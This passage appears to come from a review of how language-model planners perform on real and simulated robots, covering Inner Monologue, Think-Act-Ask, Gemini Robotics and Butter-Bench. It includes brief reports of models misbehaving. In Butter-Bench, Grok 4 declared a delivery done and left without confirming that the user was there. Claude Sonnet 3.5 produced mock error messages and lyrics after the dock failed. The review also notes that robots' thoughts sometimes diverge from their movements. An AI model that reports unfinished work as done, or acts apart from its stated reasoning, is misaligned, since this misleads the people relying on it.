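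In this kitchen, a person supplied the lists of objects, so part of the gain reflects nearly perfect object recognition. A second trial, with a robot arm at a table, used automatic object recognition and automatic success checks. The researchers added small random errors to the arm's movements to make it fail more often. With both kinds of feedback, the arm completed 90% of 20 runs, compared with 20% when the model received only a list of objects made at the start. With only one kind of feedback, the arm completed 40% or 45%.

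Both trials varied what the model could read but did not vary whether it wrote thoughts. They support the claim that agents need observations between actions. The ALFWorld comparison between ReAct and ReAct-IM, an agent named after Inner Monologue, instead varied the agents' thoughts while both read the same observations.

Huang and colleagues also describe abilities that they did not measure in this way. In one case, the robot failed to lift a purple block because it was too heavy. After a person explained this, the model proposed finding a lighter block and finished the task. The researchers note that such behaviour was inconsistent when the prompt had no similar example.

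### Finding Alice's computer

*Think, Act, and Ask* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2023) combined thoughts, actions and questions on a physical robot. The robot had to find a particular person's belongings, such as Alice's computer in a room with three computers. At each step, GPT-4 wrote a thought and then a command to search the room, drive to an object or message the user. The robot could send up to five messages per goal, and it had to message the user whenever it judged that it had arrived.

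The researchers tested it on 20 objects, twice each, with a wheeled TIAGo robot, and on 117 objects in simulation. In each test, the user could give only one kind of help.

| What the user could tell the robot | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 28.2% |
| Whether it had found the right object | – | 54.2% |
| Which object it had found instead | 67.5% | 59.0% |
| What the right object looks like | 67.5% | 63.7% |
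| What stands near the object | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| A rough route | 72.5% | 80.3% |

On the real robot, dialogue raised success by 30 to 35 points. Even the smaller gain has an interval of about 9 to 51 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the robot that couldn't talk had only one guess, while the others could try again after a wrong one. In simulation, just being told yes or no after a guess produced half of the total gain from dialogue (second row). The researchers did not run that condition on the real robot, so it is unclear how much of the gain there came from extra guesses and how much from the content of the help.

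People who steered the simulated robot themselves succeeded 94–97% of the time and needed fewer exchanges with the user. The real robot often failed because of movement errors or objects that the vision system didn't recognise, and better questions would not have prevented these failures. Every version wrote thoughts, so the study measures only the value of dialogue.

### A planner that talks and a controller that moves

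Newer systems often divide the work between two models. Many humanoid robots use one model to plan and a second to turn the plan into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The second is usually a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and an instruction into movements.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a planner paired with an action model. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and decides what to take. It then calls the action model as a tool, giving it an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". It uses the camera images to judge when the step is complete, then sends the next instruction. The planner also handles the conversation with the user. This is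 the same loop as in ALFWorld, except that one command can start many seconds of movement.

The action model can write thoughts too. It divides an instruction into movements of a few seconds each, and can describe smaller ones, such as moving the gripper to the left. In one example, a humanoid robot is packing a bag when a bottle slips from its right hand and lands near its left. The model's next thought is to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

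The team compared the action model's performance on real robots with its thinking turned on and off, in tasks with several steps such as sorting clothes by colour. They alternated between the two versions on the same robot so that changes in the lighting or the machine would affect both. The robots made considerably more progress with thinking on.

This is the closest physical counterpart to comparing ReAct with an act-only agent, but it comes from the model's developer. As with OLMo3, turning off thinking in a model trained to think may exaggerate the benefit of thoughts. The team's explanation for the gain differs from most of those for ALFWorld. They suggest that it is easier to turn "sort the clothes" into a description of a small movement, and then turn that description into motor commands, than to go straight from the request to motor commands.

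In a second experiment, the robots attempted eight longer tasks. The action model alone, with thinking enabled, reached at most 44% of the available progress score, while the full system, which adds a planner, often came close to 80%. Three of the tasks required a web search, for instance to check which foods contain nuts, so some of the difference comes from the planner's tools and knowledge rather than its reasoning.

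The team also replaced the planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from better plans and instructions, so planning was still a major source of failure on real robots in 2025, at least with a general-purpose planner. The comparison shows the value of a better planner, but because both planners could reason, it doesn't show whether writing out thoughts helps.

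### Car parts and light bulbs

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new action model in November 2026. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. A planner kept track of the whole job while the new model controlled the arms and hands. The robot worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany and succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

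Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts (95% interval about 80% to 99%) or 960 in 1,000 (about 95% to 97%). The definition of an attempt also matters. If each part counted as one attempt, and errors were independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time.

The 96% figure is for both models working together. 凤凰网 reports no run without the planner or with reasoning turned off, so the result can't show how much the reasoning contributed. The trial is still stronger evidence than a video because it shows that the system can work in a real factory, though it covers one repetitive job with known parts.

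Results for household movements have varied much more. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's figures for the previous version, released in July 2026. A humanoid robot succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a trash bag and 32% at a dustpan task.

Google DeepMind reports that version 2.5 had success rates 30–100% higher than an earlier baseline on more than 200 tasks, depending on the type of task. Without the baseline rates, readers can't tell whether a 100% gain is a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

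### Passing the butter in an office

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) independently tests how well language models plan for a robot when they do not have to control an arm. The models operated a small wheeled robot in an office, with a camera, a map and a tray but no arms. They ran in a ReAct-style loop, with commands for driving, turning, taking photographs, waiting and exchanging messages with staff. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people also operated the robot remotely, using the same tools and without prior knowledge of the tasks or the office.

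| Task | Six models together | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 19 of 30 | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 13 of 30 | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 3 of 30 | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in legs of at most four metres | 6 of 30 | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 8 of 30 | 100% |

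Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 40% overall, compared with 95% for people. With 30 attempts, its confidence interval is about 25% to 58%, so it clearly did worse than people, but the ranking of the better models is uncertain. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the specialised planner from Google DeepMind's own tests, scored 27%, or four fewer successes than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that its training for robots helped with these tasks.

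Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and repeated failures happened to move the robot around the corner.

All these models date from 2025. The newer models in Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test navigated reliably, so current models would probably find their way around the office better. However, that test had no absent users, so it did not measure whether newer models would notice that a user was absent.

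Sharrock and colleagues found that alternating thoughts and actions was not enough for the models to work reliably in an office. They did not compare models with and without reasoning, so the same models might have done even worse without thoughts.

### When the world keeps moving

Most simulators can pause while a model computes an answer, but a real room keeps changing. The Gemini Robotics Team measured the effect of response time using recordings of real robots. They asked models five times a second whether a step was complete, and delayed each answer by the time the model took to produce it. Answers from slow models were often out of date when they arrived.

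Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a newer planner identifies the right moment to act, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Its average error is 0.96 seconds. With an error of that size, a robot that pours 30 millilitres a second would pour about 29 millilitres too much or too little.

### Stairs, false reports and absent users

A wrong command in ALFWorld usually just wastes a step, but in the Butter-Bench office, some models drove the robot down the stairs because the prompt did not say it had wheels. After the researchers added this detail, the models began avoiding stairs but often mistook them for ramps. One model tried to warn the staff about a staircase, moved closer to photograph it, and drove over the edge. It reasoned correctly about the danger but could not control the robot precisely enough to act safely.

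A robot's observations can also be false, whereas a text world describes its own state correctly. Inner Monologue's success detector sometimes reported a failed grasp as a success. If the context says the robot is holding a sponge when its hand is empty, the model can reasonably decide to carry the sponge to the user and still fail. If a success is reported as a failure, the robot repeats a step it has already completed. Huang and colleagues also saw the model ignore correct feedback and propose skills for objects that weren't there, so better sensors would not prevent every failure.

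In an early Butter-Bench test, the charging dock malfunctioned as the robot's battery was running out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to dock more than 20 times. It could not fix the dock by reasoning, but it wrote more and more about the fault, moving from practical suggestions, such as checking the dock's power, to pages of mock error messages and song lyrics. This was a single incident, and newer models did not repeat it, although Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

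People might be able to stop a robot early if they can read its thoughts. The Gemini Robotics Team says that its model's thoughts make the robot's next steps easier to predict. That depends on whether the movements follow the thoughts, and in Foutter and colleagues' driving tests they often did not.

Simulated users always reply, but people may be away from their desks or may not read a message. In Butter-Bench, Grok 4 returned to its dock six seconds after announcing that it had delivered the butter. Other models usually didn't wait either. The prompt may have contributed, because it described the staff as very busy and included an instruction to ask only necessary questions. But it can't fully explain why every model failed to notice that the user was absent, since a model could also have succeeded by looking elsewhere without asking.

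Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, by contrast, asked so many questions despite the instruction that it failed three of its five full deliveries. KnowNo's threshold could reduce unnecessary questions, but it doesn't specify how long to wait for an answer.

More recent work on robots that ask questions still relies on cooperative users. The navigation agent in *Ask to Evolve* (2026) can ask for help at any time. In simulation, a second model with access to the target and a reference route answers. A robot in a home also needs a plan for when nobody answers. In one Butter-Bench exchange, GPT-5 told a staff member that it would wait two minutes and then go back to recharge.
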